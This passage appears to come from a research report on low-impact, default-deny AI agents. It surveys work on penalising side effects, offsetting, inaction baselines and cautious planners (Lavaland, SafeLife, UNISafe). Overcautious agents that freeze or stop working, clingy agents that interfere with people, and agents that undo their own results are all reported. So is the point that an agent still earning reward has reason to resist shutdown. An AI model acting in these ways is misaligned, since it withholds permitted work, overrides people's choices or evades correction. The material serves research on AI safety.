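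Stuart_Armstrong argues against having the robot leave every bucket alone for safety. Almost any action does large and irreversible damage by the standards of some possible set of preferences, he says, so an agent that avoids all such damage can't do anything. He concludes that the robot needs to know something about what people actually care about.

In the comments, Donald Hobson suggested that the robot could judge a spill by its later consequences instead. If slightly wrong salts would make a nuclear reactor explode, even a fairly coarse description of the consequences would include the explosion. This would work for some industrial water, if the robot could predict such consequences, but spilling the bathwater has no comparable physical consequence.

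Krakovna replied that designers can adjust the penalty to the situation, for example by giving it a low weight if the robot has to put out a fire on the far side of the pool. They can also weight some changes more than others, using preferences inferred from how people have arranged the world. She thought a measure of impact could use some information about human values, as long as it needed less than learning all of them would. Stuart_Armstrong agreed. In a later interview on AXRP, Krakovna said a useful measure that ignores values is probably impossible.

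Saisubramanian and colleagues found that a simulated robot became worse at avoiding damage when its description of a situation omitted a relevant feature. The robot pushed a box across a grid in which some surfaces were easily damaged, and it learned from feedback which actions to avoid. Without the type of surface in the description, it could learn only from whether it was pushing the box, so the same description led to a penalty in one place and none in another. In a driving version, they left puddles and nearby pedestrians out of the description, and the car had similar trouble learning when it would splash someone.

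Those robots learned from penalties and had no allow list, but the missing feature would also cause trouble under default-deny. A robot that detects only whether it is pushing the box has to treat all pushing as one kind of effect. If the allow list includes pushing, the robot will push the box over the rug. If it doesn't, the robot can't deliver the box even across a bare floor, so an overly coarse description can also leave it doing nothing.

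## Whether doing nothing is always permitted and safe

The third premise of the collapse argument is that doing nothing is always permitted. This seems obvious for a cleaning robot parked in a corner, but less so for a machine that stops halfway through a job or one whose designers hold it responsible for changes other people make.

### When doing nothing causes damage

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where the car crashes if the agent takes the no-op at any point. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, make the same point about a car on a highway and extend it to other tasks that need continuous control. If the agent takes over a moving car from a person, doing nothing from the first step also ends in a crash.

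Whether default-deny permits the crash depends on what counts as an effect. Designers could compare the world with how it was when the agent started. The crash is then a change the agent has no permission to cause, so default-deny forbids it and premise 3 is false. Or they could compare the world with how it would have turned out if the agent had done nothing. Doing nothing then never has any effects, so premise 3 is true, but default-deny permits the crash.

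Under the first comparison, an agent can run out of permitted options. For example, a tree may have fallen across the road, too close for the car to brake in time. The agent could swerve through a hedge, but it has no information about whether it may damage hedges. If it lets go of the wheel, the car hits the tree. Default-deny forbids both, and the linear program of Zhang and colleagues would have no solution. What the car does then depends on the fallback its designers chose for such cases. If the fallback is to stop sending commands, the agent does nothing, even though its rules forbid that.

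### Sunstein's argument against strong precaution

Cass Sunstein, a legal scholar, found the same problem in health and environmental regulation. In *Laws of Fear* (2005) he calls the precautionary principle incoherent and potentially paralyzing, because there are risks on every side. He had argued this in detail in a law review article, *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). He attacks the strong version of the principle, which requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. The United Nations World Charter for Nature (1982) comes close to default-deny, since under it activities should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects.

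Sunstein objects that regulating is also risky. Long testing protects patients from dangerous drugs, but it also delays drugs that would have saved lives. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal instead.

Sunstein gives figures for one of his cases, a proposal to lower the American limit on arsenic in drinking water from 50 to 10 parts per billion. In the worst case, keeping the old limit would cause over a hundred deaths a year. But the new limit would cost more than $200 million a year, and by one estimate, every $7.25 million spent on regulation leads to one death. On that estimate, the new limit could cause almost thirty deaths a year. It could also force some local water companies to close, leaving people to dig private wells with even more arsenic in them. Sunstein argues only that a principle forbidding every course with a plausible risk of death would forbid both limits,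 and he doesn't vouch for any of these figures.

If doing nothing also has novel effects, a consistent ban on such effects forbids it along with everything else. The agent collapses into inaction only if its designers have exempted inaction from the ban, either deliberately or by making it the fallback.

Sunstein is writing about risks of harm, whereas default-deny forbids effects that the agent doesn't know to be acceptable. A parked cleaning robot has probably spent thousands of hours standing still, and its designers have presumably accepted the results. His argument therefore applies to default-deny only where doing nothing has an effect that nobody has approved, as it does in the car.

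Sunstein wants regulators to weigh the risks on both sides. In *Laws of Fear*, he also accepts worst-case reasoning, mainly for potential catastrophes whose probability scientists can't estimate. In those cases, regulators would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. An agent using this rule in the car would compare the worst that could result from damaging the hedge with the worst that could result from hitting the tree, and would give doing nothing no special treatment.

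### Judging omissions differently from acts

Designers could defend the exemption by pointing out that people often judge omissions more leniently than acts. Pushing a stranger into a river is worse than failing to jump in after him. If default-deny covers only what the agent does, not what it fails to prevent, doing nothing is always permitted and the paralysis Sunstein describes doesn't arise.

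This reply assumes that designers can tell acts from omissions. Krakovna said on AXRP that doing nothing is usually well defined in toy environments but much less so in the real world. If doing nothing means switching off the motors, a robot arm holding a tray of glasses may drop it. If it means keeping still, the motors must keep running. The exemption covers a different policy in each case.

The reply also assumes that nobody is relying on the agent to act. A lifeguard who watches a swimmer drown can't excuse herself by saying that she did nothing, because people went into the water expecting her to help. Passengers in a self-driving car rely on it in much the same way.

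Finally, the world has to be reasonably safe when the agent leaves it alone. Sunstein thinks people often take this for granted. *Laws of Fear* argues that the precautionary principle looks workable partly because people tend to believe that nature is benevolent and to mind losses from the status quo more than missed gains. These tendencies may explain why an exemption for inaction feels natural, but they don't show that it is wrong. Leaving things alone is probably safe in a tidy living room, but not in a kitchen where a pan has caught fire.

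The exemption therefore makes sense for a robot that nobody depends on from moment to moment, in a place where little goes wrong by itself. Outside those conditions, an agent can obey default-deny and still let people come to serious harm.

### Agents that stop people from changing things

If designers measure a robot's effects by comparing the world with its starting state, they also count changes that other people make. A visitor who opens a door can then put a motionless robot in breach of its rules. The robot may be able to prevent the breach using only effects it is allowed to cause. For instance, if it is allowed to change its own location, it can park in front of the door. Default-deny would then let the robot block the visitor but not stay still.

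Turner calls this problem clinginess. A clingy agent avoids breaking vases and also stops people from breaking them. Penalizing novel effects can have the same result as banning them. Suppose a robot loses 3 points for each novel effect, a family cooking dinner will cause 20 of them, and locking the kitchen door counts as one. The robot loses 60 points if it leaves the family alone and 3 if it locks them out.

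Krakovna and colleagues produced this kind of interference in a simulated restaurant. A conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer, who eats it if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, and the trip takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the sushi off the belt. Without a penalty, the agent left the sushi alone most of the time. When it was penalized for losing options that had been open in the starting state, it took the dish off the belt, because nobody can do anything else with the sushi once the customer has eaten it. The agent interfered because it was penalized for something the customer did. These penalties measured lost options rather than novelty, but a penalty on novel effects could cause the same problem.

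In the extreme case, an agent would do best by keeping everyone in stasis, unable to change anything. One commenter on Turner's work doubted that it would go so far, because immobilizing people is itself a very large effect and the penalty should discourage it. Whether it does depends on how the designers measure effects. If they use object classes, as Turner did in his allow-list agent, locking a person in a bedroom changes the class of neither the person nor the door, so the agent might incur no penalty. Turner did not know how to count "stopping humans from having effects" as an effect without giving the agent a strong incentive to undo its own work.

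### Comparing with a world without the agent

The usual fix is to compare what happens with the inaction baseline, which is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing. In the restaurant, the customer would have eaten the sushi anyway, so the agent gets no penalty when he does. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with this baseline went to the goal and almost always left the sushi alone.

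The inaction baseline makes premise 3 true by definition, since doing nothing can't differ from itself. It also creates an incentive called offsetting. In another environment, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break when it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. In the comparison world the vase breaks, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt. It did this under nearly every penalty that applied to removing the vase.

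A stepwise baseline avoids offsetting by comparing, at every step, the effect of the agent's latest action with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead. Once the vase is off the belt, leaving it there is the default, and the agent gains nothing by putting it back. In experiments, the agent left the vase safe under every penalty tested with the stepwise baseline.

But the stepwise baseline works badly when the agent is driving on the winding road. Doing nothing at any moment would crash the car, so the agent isn't penalized for lesser damage that the crash would have caused anyway. Krakovna and colleagues point out that it could spill coffee all over the car without penalty. They suggest comparing the agent's actions with a policy of following the road instead, but such a policy is hard to define without knowing the task.

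The stepwise baseline also discourages an agent from cleaning up after itself. On AXRP, Krakovna described an agent that has to open the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind may knock things over or a burglar may get in. We want the agent to close the door, but once the door is open, doing nothing would leave it open, so the baseline penalizes closing it.

Krakovna at first preferred the stepwise baseline but changed her mind because of cases like this. She now thinks it is better to compare outcomes with inaction from the start of the task and to prevent bad offsetting through the reward, for example by rewarding the agent at every step when the vase is intact. Lindner and colleagues object that an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing its task has a reason to stop people from turning it off, and that many tasks have no clear finishing point. They consider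 offsetting an unsolved problem.

The comparison is even harder when other people are involved. If a robot moves a vase to the edge of a table and a person then breaks it, the designers have to decide whether the breakage counts against the robot. Counting everything people do in response to the robot gives it a reason to control them, but leaving their responses out lets it avoid the penalty by getting a person to break the vase. Turner suspected that any solution would involve value judgements about which kinds of influence on people are acceptable.

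He also pointed out that people wouldn't carry on as before if an expensive agent did nothing. They might well decide that the design had failed and try another one. A realistic comparison world would then contain a different agent, and the designers would need to predict what that agent would do.

Chance is a further difficulty. If there is a 10% chance that somebody will come in and eat the sushi, the agent should leave it for them if they are coming and shouldn't destroy it if they aren't. The agent can't work out which case it is in from an average over the two. Krakovna's partial solution is to rerun the simulation with the same random numbers, but she doesn't know how to do this in the real world.

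The inaction baseline can even bring back the collapse into inaction. As Lindner and colleagues explain, many real environments are chaotic, so small disturbances grow into large differences. A robot that crosses a room moves some air, and weeks later the weather is different from what it would have been. Measured against the inaction baseline, nearly everything the robot does has an enormous effect. A high penalty weight therefore makes it do nothing, while a low one may let it do real damage, because the penalty doesn't distinguish a hurricane from an ordinary change in the weather. Better prediction makes this worse, since an agent that foresees more consequences is penalized for more of them. Coarser descriptions of the world help only partly, because the changes may be large enough to show up in them too.

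### Shah's claim about values, safety and usefulness

To tell a hurricane from a shower, a measure needs some information about what people care about. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, turned this difficulty into a general claim during an online discussion of Turner's work. He argued that no penalty can have all three of these properties:

- **Objectivity:** it does not depend on human values.
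- **Safety:** it prevents every catastrophic plan.
- **Usefulness:** it still lets the agent do useful things.

He showed how easily a penalty can have the first two without the third. Let the agent's task be worth at most 1 and let doing nothing always be worth 0. The penalty is 2 for every policy except doing nothing, which carries no penalty. The best that any active policy can score is

> 1 − 2 = −1

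so the agent does nothing. Shah noted that a penalty of 1.01 would work just as well. Neither version requires any knowledge of human values, and the agent never carries out a catastrophic plan. It never does anything else either. The example also takes for granted that doing nothing is safe. If the agent were driving and its reward ignored crashes, it would let go of the wheel, because a score of 0 beats −1.

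Turner had published a list of properties that a good measure of impact should have. He replied that the constant penalty lacked one of them because it did not capture a natural concept of impact. Shah answered that people can disagree about what is natural, but not about whether the constant penalty is useless. He wanted the list to require explicitly that the agent can do things, and Turner said he was thinking about adding this.

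The constant penalty is only one example of a safe and objective penalty that is useless. To argue that every such penalty must be useless, Shah relied on the idea that the size of a change differs from its importance to people. If people had cared enormously about no machine ever beating them at the board game Go, a program that won would have been a catastrophe, even though building one disturbs very little. A measure that ignores values must either allow the program or be strict enough to block useful projects that disturb the world just as little.

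Turner was not convinced, and asked for a realistic catastrophe with a small objective impact, saying he had yet to see one. He also said nobody had found a goal that his agent could not pursue in some low-impact way, even if the penalty ruled out particular methods. Shah tentatively suggested designing a robot to care for elderly people as such a goal. He thought Turner's penalty would either prevent the agent from doing this or allow a catastrophic plan for some other goal.

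They also discussed whether the penalty could reflect human values indirectly. Turner's penalty measures changes in the agent's ability to pursue other goals, and people who dislike what the agent is doing may turn it off, which would greatly change that ability. The agent therefore has some reason to act in ways people approve of. Shah welcomed this but thought it covered only part of the problem. If an asteroid were about to hit the Earth, the agent might know that people wanted the asteroid stopped and still be unable to act. He also argued that the more a measure relies on approval, the less independent of values it is.

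Shah said that he believed his claim but had not proved it, and that his argument was not strong enough to convince everyone. Turner, who had been working on his measure for only two months, warned that it is hard to distinguish something that can't be done from something that nobody yet knows how to do. Shah then took the more modest position that anyone who proposes a measure should explain why the argument doesn't apply to it.

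On AXRP, Krakovna said she "pretty much" agreed with Shah, but didn't think it very important for a measure to be independent of values. She was unsure whether building preferences into a measure would be easier than teaching the agent human values in general. She thought a separate penalty for side effects might be easier for people to inspect and understand than a single reward that covers everything.

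Default-deny contains some information about values, because the allow list records what people have accepted. But it has none about unlisted effects, so where every useful plan has a novel effect, a hard ban works like Shah's constant penalty. If his claim is true, designers have to give the agent more information about what people will accept, including information about effects it has never seen. A better measure of novelty or a better penalty weight would not solve the problem.

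## Experiments with cautious agents

An agent can learn something about what people will accept from the reward function its designer wrote. The designer had certain situations in mind, so the function is a poor guide in other situations. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a simulated robot that works out which parts of its reward function it can trust and assumes the worst about the rest when it plans.

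### Why training without lava leaves its value open

In one example, Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly while keeping off the grass. She has only dirt and grass in mind, but the robot later comes to a patch of lava. Her reward function gives lava an arbitrary value, so a robot that optimizes the function as written may drive into it.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants. A route ξ has a list of feature counts φ(ξ), such as the number of cells of each terrain it crosses, and its reward is the weighted sum wᵀφ(ξ). Alice writes down some weights w̃, which lead the robot to take routes with average counts φ̃ in the training world. The robot assumes that she chose weights that work well there. In one of their approximations, the probability that w are the weights she really wants is

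> P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β wᵀφ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is what the robot believed beforehand, and β is how good it thinks Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) adds up the scores, under w, of all the routes the robot could have taken in training.

No training route crosses lava, so the weight on lava is multiplied by zero everywhere in this formula. If the robot's earlier beliefs did not link lava to other terrains, reading Alice's reward function does not change its beliefs about lava. For example, if it thought the weight could be anything from −10 to 10, it still considers that whole range possible. It does learn something about grass, because a different weight on grass could have led to different routes.

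### How worst-case planning works

Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. A robot that maximizes its average reward acts as if each weight were equal to its mean, so it ignores how widely the possible values vary. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have it draw a sample of possible weights and choose the route with the best worst case:

> ξ* = the route with the highest value of min over sampled w of wᵀφ(ξ)

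The robot then scores lava using the lowest weight in its sample. Its sampled weights for dirt are closer together, so a detour over dirt usually looks better. Drawing more samples can only lower a route's worst case, so it tends to make the robot avoid unfamiliar terrain more.

The robot can also assume the worst case separately at each step, which is more cautious. Suppose the target is worth 8 points, and the only route crosses some marsh and some sand. In one sample the robot loses 5 points on the marsh and none on the sand, and in the other it is the reverse. A robot that evaluates the whole route loses 5 points in either sample, so it scores the route at 3 and sets off. A robot that assumes the worst case at each step subtracts 5 points for the marsh and another 5 for the sand, so it scores the route at −2 and stays where it is.

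Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found the stepwise version much more reliable at avoiding lava. They suspect this is because, at each step, one sample only has to contain a bad value for one terrain, whereas for a whole route, a single sample has to contain bad values for every dangerous terrain.

### The four Lavaland conditions

They tested the robot in a grid world called Lavaland. The training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, while the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. There were four conditions:

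- **Side effects:** The robot could recognize lava, but nothing in training had shown what lava was worth.
- **Reward hacking:** Two sensors agreed about every cell in training. In the test, some new cells looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other.
- **Raw observations:** The robot had no lava detector and saw each cell as a list of 50 numbers. The designer fitted a reward to these numbers using 1,000 examples of dirt, grass and target cells.
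- **Classifier features:** A program first labelled each cell as dirt, grass or target, and the reward depended on the label.

In the first two conditions, the cautious robot entered lava less often than a robot that took the reward literally. It also avoided cells that looked like the target to only one sensor. Results with raw observations were similar. All the methods did worse with the classifier, which had no label for lava and could classify a lava cell as the target. The robot could not be cautious about lava that was described to it as something familiar, and coarse descriptions of effects cause the same problem.

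Hadfield-Menell and colleagues measured only how often the robot entered lava. A robot that never left its starting square would have scored perfectly, so the results don't show how much useful work this caution prevents. Lava also covered only 5% of the map, so there was usually a way around it. They acknowledge one drawback: the robot avoids good surprises as well as bad ones, so it would steer clear of a giant pot of gold if it had never seen one.

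### Choosing what counts as zero

Worst-case values also depend on what the robot compares them with. Suppose it is choosing between two actions, and its designers happen to describe the second with a list of zeros. The second action then scores 0 under any weights, so the robot will choose it unless the first action is better under every set of weights in the sample.

The zero point of a description is usually arbitrary, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried three reference points. In the first, the starting state is worth zero, so the robot tends to stay where it is when very unsure about rewards. In the second, the average feature counts from training are worth zero, so an uncertain robot tries to behave as it did in training. The third compares each route with the other routes available under the same weights.

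A small example with invented numbers shows why the choice matters. Every route from the robot to its target crosses a band of unknown terrain. The robot thinks the target is worth either 2 or 10 points, and that crossing the terrain will either add or subtract 4 points. It treats every combination as possible and looks for the worst case over the whole route.

| What counts as zero | Worst case for crossing | Worst case for staying | Choice |
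|---|---|---|---|
| Staying at the start | 2 − 4 = −2 | 0 | Stays |
| Reaching the target over familiar ground, as in training | −4 | −10 | Crosses |

With the first reference point, the robot stays because the target might not be worth the crossing. With the second, it also counts the loss of the target against staying, and that loss could be as large as 10 points. But the second reference point helps only if the possible loss from the unknown terrain is small enough. If the robot could lose or gain 12 points by crossing, it would stay with either reference point. A robot that planned with averages would cross every time, because the terrain's average effect is zero.

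In Lavaland, the reference point based on training worked best. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the training and test maps being similar, so the robot could usually find a route like those from training. They expected the best reference point to depend on the situation.

### Cautious planners that can ask questions

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023), a single-author preprint, combines cautious planning with questions to a simulated person. A robot moves through 12×12 grids that contain walls and goals. Each of the remaining cells has a list of features, and the robot doesn't know how much each feature is worth. Each question lists several reward functions, and the simulated person picks the one that works best in a given grid.

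Liampas compared four cautious planners with a bold one that maximized average reward. Two of the cautious planners used each cell's worst reward among 10 or 100 samples. The other two used each cell's average reward minus 1 or 100 times its variance.

Pictures of one grid show the strictest version of each method, one using 100 samples and the other a multiplier of 100. Both times, the robot stayed near its starting point because the rewards elsewhere were too small to make up for the uncertainty. Liampas calls this "blindness to success": the robot gives certainty so much weight that it ignores its goal and stays where uncertainty is low.

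While the robot was unsure about the rewards, the cautious planner earned much less reward than the bold one. The gap closed abruptly at about the point where the bold planner became optimal, when the robot was almost certain what the person wanted. Caution therefore reduced reward most while the robot had the most reason to be cautious. The mildest variance penalty, with a multiplier of 1, gave the best overall results for both reward and certainty, so making the planner stricter improved neither.

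A variance penalty can also favour harm. Suppose one action always loses 5 points, while another gains either 0 or 20 with equal probability. The second has an average of 10 and a variance of 100, so with a multiplier of 1 it scores −90. If the robot can't stay where it is, it will choose the certain loss, even though the other action can't lose anything. Liampas warns of this possibility for very large multipliers.

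One of his experiments introduced new features in each of six batches of grids, as a robot might encounter at work. He asked two questions per batch, and the simulated person answered each one separately for five grids. The robot reached optimal performance after about 40 answers. While the robot was very uncertain, the total reward of the cautious planner's routes had almost half the variance of the bold planner's.

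But 40 answers make up only four of the six batches, so the robot seems to have performed optimally before the last features appeared. This could happen if it was choosing from a limited list of reward functions, since learning about old features would also rule out some possibilities for the new ones. A household robot can't rely on this. Liampas also points out that his simulated person knew the true reward function, whereas a real person would find it hard to judge a reward function from its weights.

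### Filters that treat the unfamiliar as dangerous

Later experiments with physical robots use rules closer to a ban on novelty. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, built a filter called UNISafe that overrides a robot's actions when they look unsafe. The filter uses a learned model to predict what each action will do. Several other predictors, trained on the same data, also forecast the result. If their forecasts differ by more than a threshold, the filter treats the predicted result as a failure, as it would a toppled tower of blocks.

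One example shows why a designer might forbid novel effects by default. A model had learned to predict a toy car's movements, but its training data never showed the car entering one of two forbidden areas. For the case where the car drove into that area, the model predicted that it would vanish and reappear somewhere safe. A filter that relied on this prediction would have let the car drive in.

Seo and colleagues warn that too strict a threshold makes the filter overly conservative, while too loose a threshold lets unfamiliar situations through. They set the threshold using recorded robot movements that the model had not trained on, so that familiar movements pass with at least a chosen probability.

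This limits how often the filter blocks familiar actions, but not how often it blocks harmless new ones, because the recordings contain only familiar movements. The second rate is the one that matters for collapse into inaction. Seo and colleagues report that the filter prevented failures effectively in three tasks, including one in which a person used a remotely controlled robot arm to play Jenga. When the filter intervened, it steered the robot back towards familiar situations instead of stopping it.

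In *Safe Stochastic Explorer*, Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues (2026) let a robot enter unfamiliar states that are similar enough to ones it has already measured. Each state has a danger level, which the robot must keep below a known limit. They assume that the danger level can't change by more than L for each unit of distance between states. Suppose the robot measures a danger level of 2 where it stands, the limit is 10, and L is 4. Everything within (10 − 2)/4 = 2 units is safe. If L were 16, the safe distance would be only half a unit, and a robot whose next possible position was one unit away couldn't move.

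Their method estimates danger statistically, so it limits the probability of a violation instead of ruling one out. In the version for grid-like worlds, the robot must also be able to reach a new state safely even if it slips, and have a guaranteed way back to its starting area. An agent like this can generalize from doormats to carpets, but only where similar things are about equally dangerous. Stuart_Armstrong's buckets of water break this assumption, because someone may care far more about one of two nearly identical buckets. To allow for such cases, L would have to be so large that the robot could hardly move.

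### SafeLife

The clearest figures on how much useful work caution can prevent come from experiments with a penalty unrelated to novelty. *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a set of grid worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. An agent earns points by building patterns on marked squares or by removing unwanted ones, then leaves through an exit. Fragile green patterns nearby don't affect the reward, but a careless agent will destroy them. Some boards also have spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

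They trained agents with a penalty of λ for every cell that differed from the starting board, apart from cells containing the agent or its goals. They tested each agent ten times on each of 100 boards. In the table below, the first number in each pair is the share of the task completed, and the second is the damage to green patterns, as a share of the most damage the agent could have done.

| Task | λ = 0 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.5 | λ = 2 |
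|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Building, no spawners | 0.48 / 0.35 | 0.48 / 0.33 | 0.42 / 0.21 | 0.26 / 0.13 | 0.27 / 0.13 |
| Removing, no spawners | 0.76 / 0.27 | 0.70 / 0.21 | 0.70 / 0.19 | 0.49 / 0.12 | 0.53 / 0.10 |
| Building, with spawners | 0.48 / 0.27 | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.23 | 0.03 / 0.07 | – |
| Removing, with spawners | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.70 / 0.23 | 0.29 / 0.10 | 0.01 / 0.01 | – |

On boards without spawners, raising the penalty λ from 0 to 1 reduced the damage in the building task by 40% and the work done by only about an eighth. Wainwright and Eckersley thought λ = 1 gave a good balance on these boards, although the agents still did a lot of damage. Larger penalties pushed the agents towards inaction. The average run in the removal task also lengthened, from 69 steps at λ = 0 to 562 at λ = 2.

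On boards with spawners, agents with the same penalty completed almost none of their tasks. At λ = 1.5, the agent with the removal task completed 1% of it and caused almost no damage, which looks very much like a collapse into inaction. The agent with the building task completed only 3% of it, but did more damage to yellow patterns than an agent with no penalty (0.27 compared with 0.09).

In the removal task, damage to yellow patterns rose from 0.09 without a penalty to 0.91 at λ = 0.5, then fell to 0.87 at λ = 1 and 0.11 at λ = 1.5. (The yellow cells change at random, so the score is about 0.1 even if the agent leaves them alone.) The penalty compared the board with its starting state, so each new yellow cell increased the penalty, and the agent destroyed them. Wainwright and Eckersley say that such an agent would destroy the spawners rather than let them produce new cells. The same clinginess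 led the agent in the sushi restaurant to interfere with the customer's meal.

A third task only required the agent to reach the exit. It did so in 64.0% of runs without a penalty, 6.7% with λ = 0.1, and 3.4% with λ = 0.2. Damage to green patterns rose from 0.62 to 0.65 and then 0.75. The results varied so much between runs that this increase may mean little, but the agent clearly lost most of its usefulness without becoming any safer.

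The reason the agents stopped working is less clear. Under the linear program of Zhang and colleagues, standing still can be provably the best permitted policy, but a SafeLife agent may have failed to learn a better one. On boards with spawners, the penalty seemed random to the agents and obscured the reward. The agents also had no memory, so obstacles could leave them stuck in loops even without a penalty. On boards without spawners, Wainwright and Eckersley tested only one trained agent for each setting, so small differences, such as the slight recovery at λ = 2, may be due to chance.

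### The freezing robot

In *Unfreezing the robot*, Trautman and Krause (2010) studied the "freezing robot" problem, in which a robot's planner classifies every path forward through a crowd as unsafe. The robot then stops, although there is usually a way through.

This can happen when uncertainty grows over time. A simple planner predicts each pedestrian's path separately, assuming a roughly constant speed, and its predictions become less accurate further into the future. If its estimate of a person's sideways speed could be off by half a metre per second, then after four seconds the person could be up to two metres to either side of the predicted position, which covers the full width of a four-metre corridor. A robot that has to avoid every place where the person might be then has no path left.

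Better prediction doesn't solve the problem, however. In his thesis, *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, Trautman (2013) considered a robot that knows exactly where everyone will walk. Each additional person takes up more of the floor, so a dense enough crowd still leaves no gap. Even a few people walking shoulder to shoulder can force the robot into a long detour. Trautman concluded that the main mistake is treating people's paths as fixed, when people make room for one another.

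He tested this in 488 runs in a dining hall at the California Institute of Technology. A planner that modelled people as cooperative did about as well as human operators in crowds of nearly one person per square metre. A planner that did not model cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. Avoiding people above all else was not even safe, since one robot hit a wall while trying to keep out of their way.

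The robot among pedestrians knows that it must not hit them and is unsure only about where they will go, so its problem does not involve a novel effect. A default-deny robot may be able to predict exactly what it will do to a carpet but not know whether the owner minds. The owner's permission would solve the second robot's problem but not the first's. The two robots make a similar mistake about people, though, because the first plans as if pedestrians will never step aside and the second plans as if its owner will object to everything she hasn't approved.

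### Which results bear on the ban

Few of these experiments directly test a ban on novel effects. Of the recent ones, UNISafe comes closest because it treats unfamiliar results as failures. Zhang and colleagues' carpet grids used a real ban but always had a clear path. Lavaland, Liampas's grids and Turner's 100 grids made agents wary of unfamiliar things without forbidding them. Only Liampas's results include robots that hardly left their starting point.

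SafeLife penalized its agents for changing a cell even if they had made the same change thousands of times, so it tests a general penalty on change, not a penalty on novelty. Its results support the claim that too high a penalty weight can stop useful work, but they can't show how often a penalty on novelty would do so. The freezing robot is only an analogy for this kind of inaction.

A more decisive experiment would put harmless novel effects on every route, vary how strictly the agent avoids them, and count completed tasks as well as damage.

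## Exempting the effects that the task requires

Even if every route has a novel effect, a robot could still act if its rules allowed the effects its task requires. An order to turn off a switch gives the robot permission to change the switch. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) describes research on low-impact agents as concerned with the "do nothing else" part of an order. It is hard to decide what "else" covers, because the robot may not be able to reach the switch without dirtying the carpet.

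A task-relevance exemption permits a novel effect because the task requires it or because it follows from the task. Designers can define the exemption's scope in at least four ways.

### Four versions of the exemption

The goal exemption permits only the change the user asked for. The necessity exemption permits any effect that every successful plan must have, such as breaking eggs for an omelette. The follow-on exemption permits whatever the achieved goal leads to, so a robot asked to turn off a light switch may leave the room dark. The best-plan exemption permits every effect of whichever plan does the task best.

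Both this division and the following test of it are this report's own analysis. The test uses Zhang and colleagues' two-path example, in which the upper path changes unknown features 1 and 2 and the lower path changes unknown features 1 and 3.

| Exemption | Unknown features it frees | What the robot does |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | None | Stays put |
| Necessity | 1 | Stays put |
| Follow-on | None | Stays put |
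| Best plan (upper path) | 1 and 2 | Turns off the switch |

The goal exemption doesn't help, because the robot already had permission to change the switch. Follow-on effects begin only once the switch is off, and the robot gets stuck before then. The necessity exemption lets the robot change feature 1, which both paths change, but the robot must also change feature 2 or feature 3. Neither of those changes is necessary by itself, since each path avoids one of them.

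Only the best-plan exemption lets the robot act, and it does this by allowing all of that plan's effects by default. The robot therefore goes wrong 70% of the time, as the default-allow robot did. The exemption also allows harm that a harmless detour would avoid. In the room with the box and the vase, the best plan knocks over the vase to save a moment.

A designer could protect the vase by applying the necessity test to whole sets of effects. The robot is then allowed to follow a plan unless another successful plan would cause only some of the same novel effects, or none. The detour around the vase causes none, so the robot is not allowed to take the straight route. In the two-path example, neither path's effects include all of the other's, so the robot is allowed to take either. It still has only a 30% chance of choosing a path the user accepts.

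That chance depends on what the user knew when she gave the order. Suppose she knows the building well and would never have sent the robot unless at least one path was acceptable. Both paths change feature 1, so it must then be free, and applying the necessity exemption to it is correct. The upper path is acceptable with probability 0.30/0.42, or about 71%. Taking it is better than standing still unless an unacceptable change is more than 2.5 times as bad as success is good. Without this assumption about the user, that limit was about 0.43 times.

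If she was thinking only of the switch, the robot learns nothing about feature 1 from her order. The necessity exemption then lets it change a feature that she wants left alone half the time. Users who lack the time or foresight to mention everything relevant may well be in this position, so the exemption is safest when the user already understands what the task requires.

### Follow-on effects

*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor et al., 2016) gives the example of an AI system that has to build a house for a homeless family. The system should not tear down nearby houses for materials, but a rule against large effects in general would also penalize it for improving the family's life. Taylor and colleagues want a measure that penalizes large "unnecessary" side effects but not large "intended" effects.

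Taylor and colleagues suggest that follow-on effects are roughly those that the achieved goal causes. An agent could test for them using Judea Pearl's formal account of counterfactuals. It would set "the house is standing" to true in its model of the world, without simulating any building work, and see what else changes. The family now has somewhere to live, so that is a follow-on effect. The neighbours' houses are still there, so demolishing them would not be one. Taylor and colleagues expect follow-on effects to match intended effects imperfectly.

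Without such an exemption, a hard ban could stop the builder even if every brick it laid was on the allow list, because the family's new life would be a novel effect. A penalty could instead lead the agent to offset its own success. *Low impact*, an article on the website Arbital, describes one agent that cures cancer and then keeps the world's yearly death figures constant, and another that paints cars pink and obscures people's vision so that they can't notice.

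TurnTrout thought his allow list avoided the problem of the house, because it defines side effects as changes to particular objects. He also thought it would keep an agent from offsetting a cancer cure by killing an equal number of people. But one commenter thought the list would prevent such offsetting only if it included all the important long-term consequences of the cure, such as people living longer, and that these would be hard to capture.

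Exempting every follow-on effect permits too much. In the example from *Low impact*, an agent paints a car with self-replicating pink nanomachines, which keep replicating after the car is pink. Their spread follows from achieving the goal, just as people noticing the colour does. People would accept the noticing but not the spread, and a rule that exempts only the effects people would accept needs information about human values.

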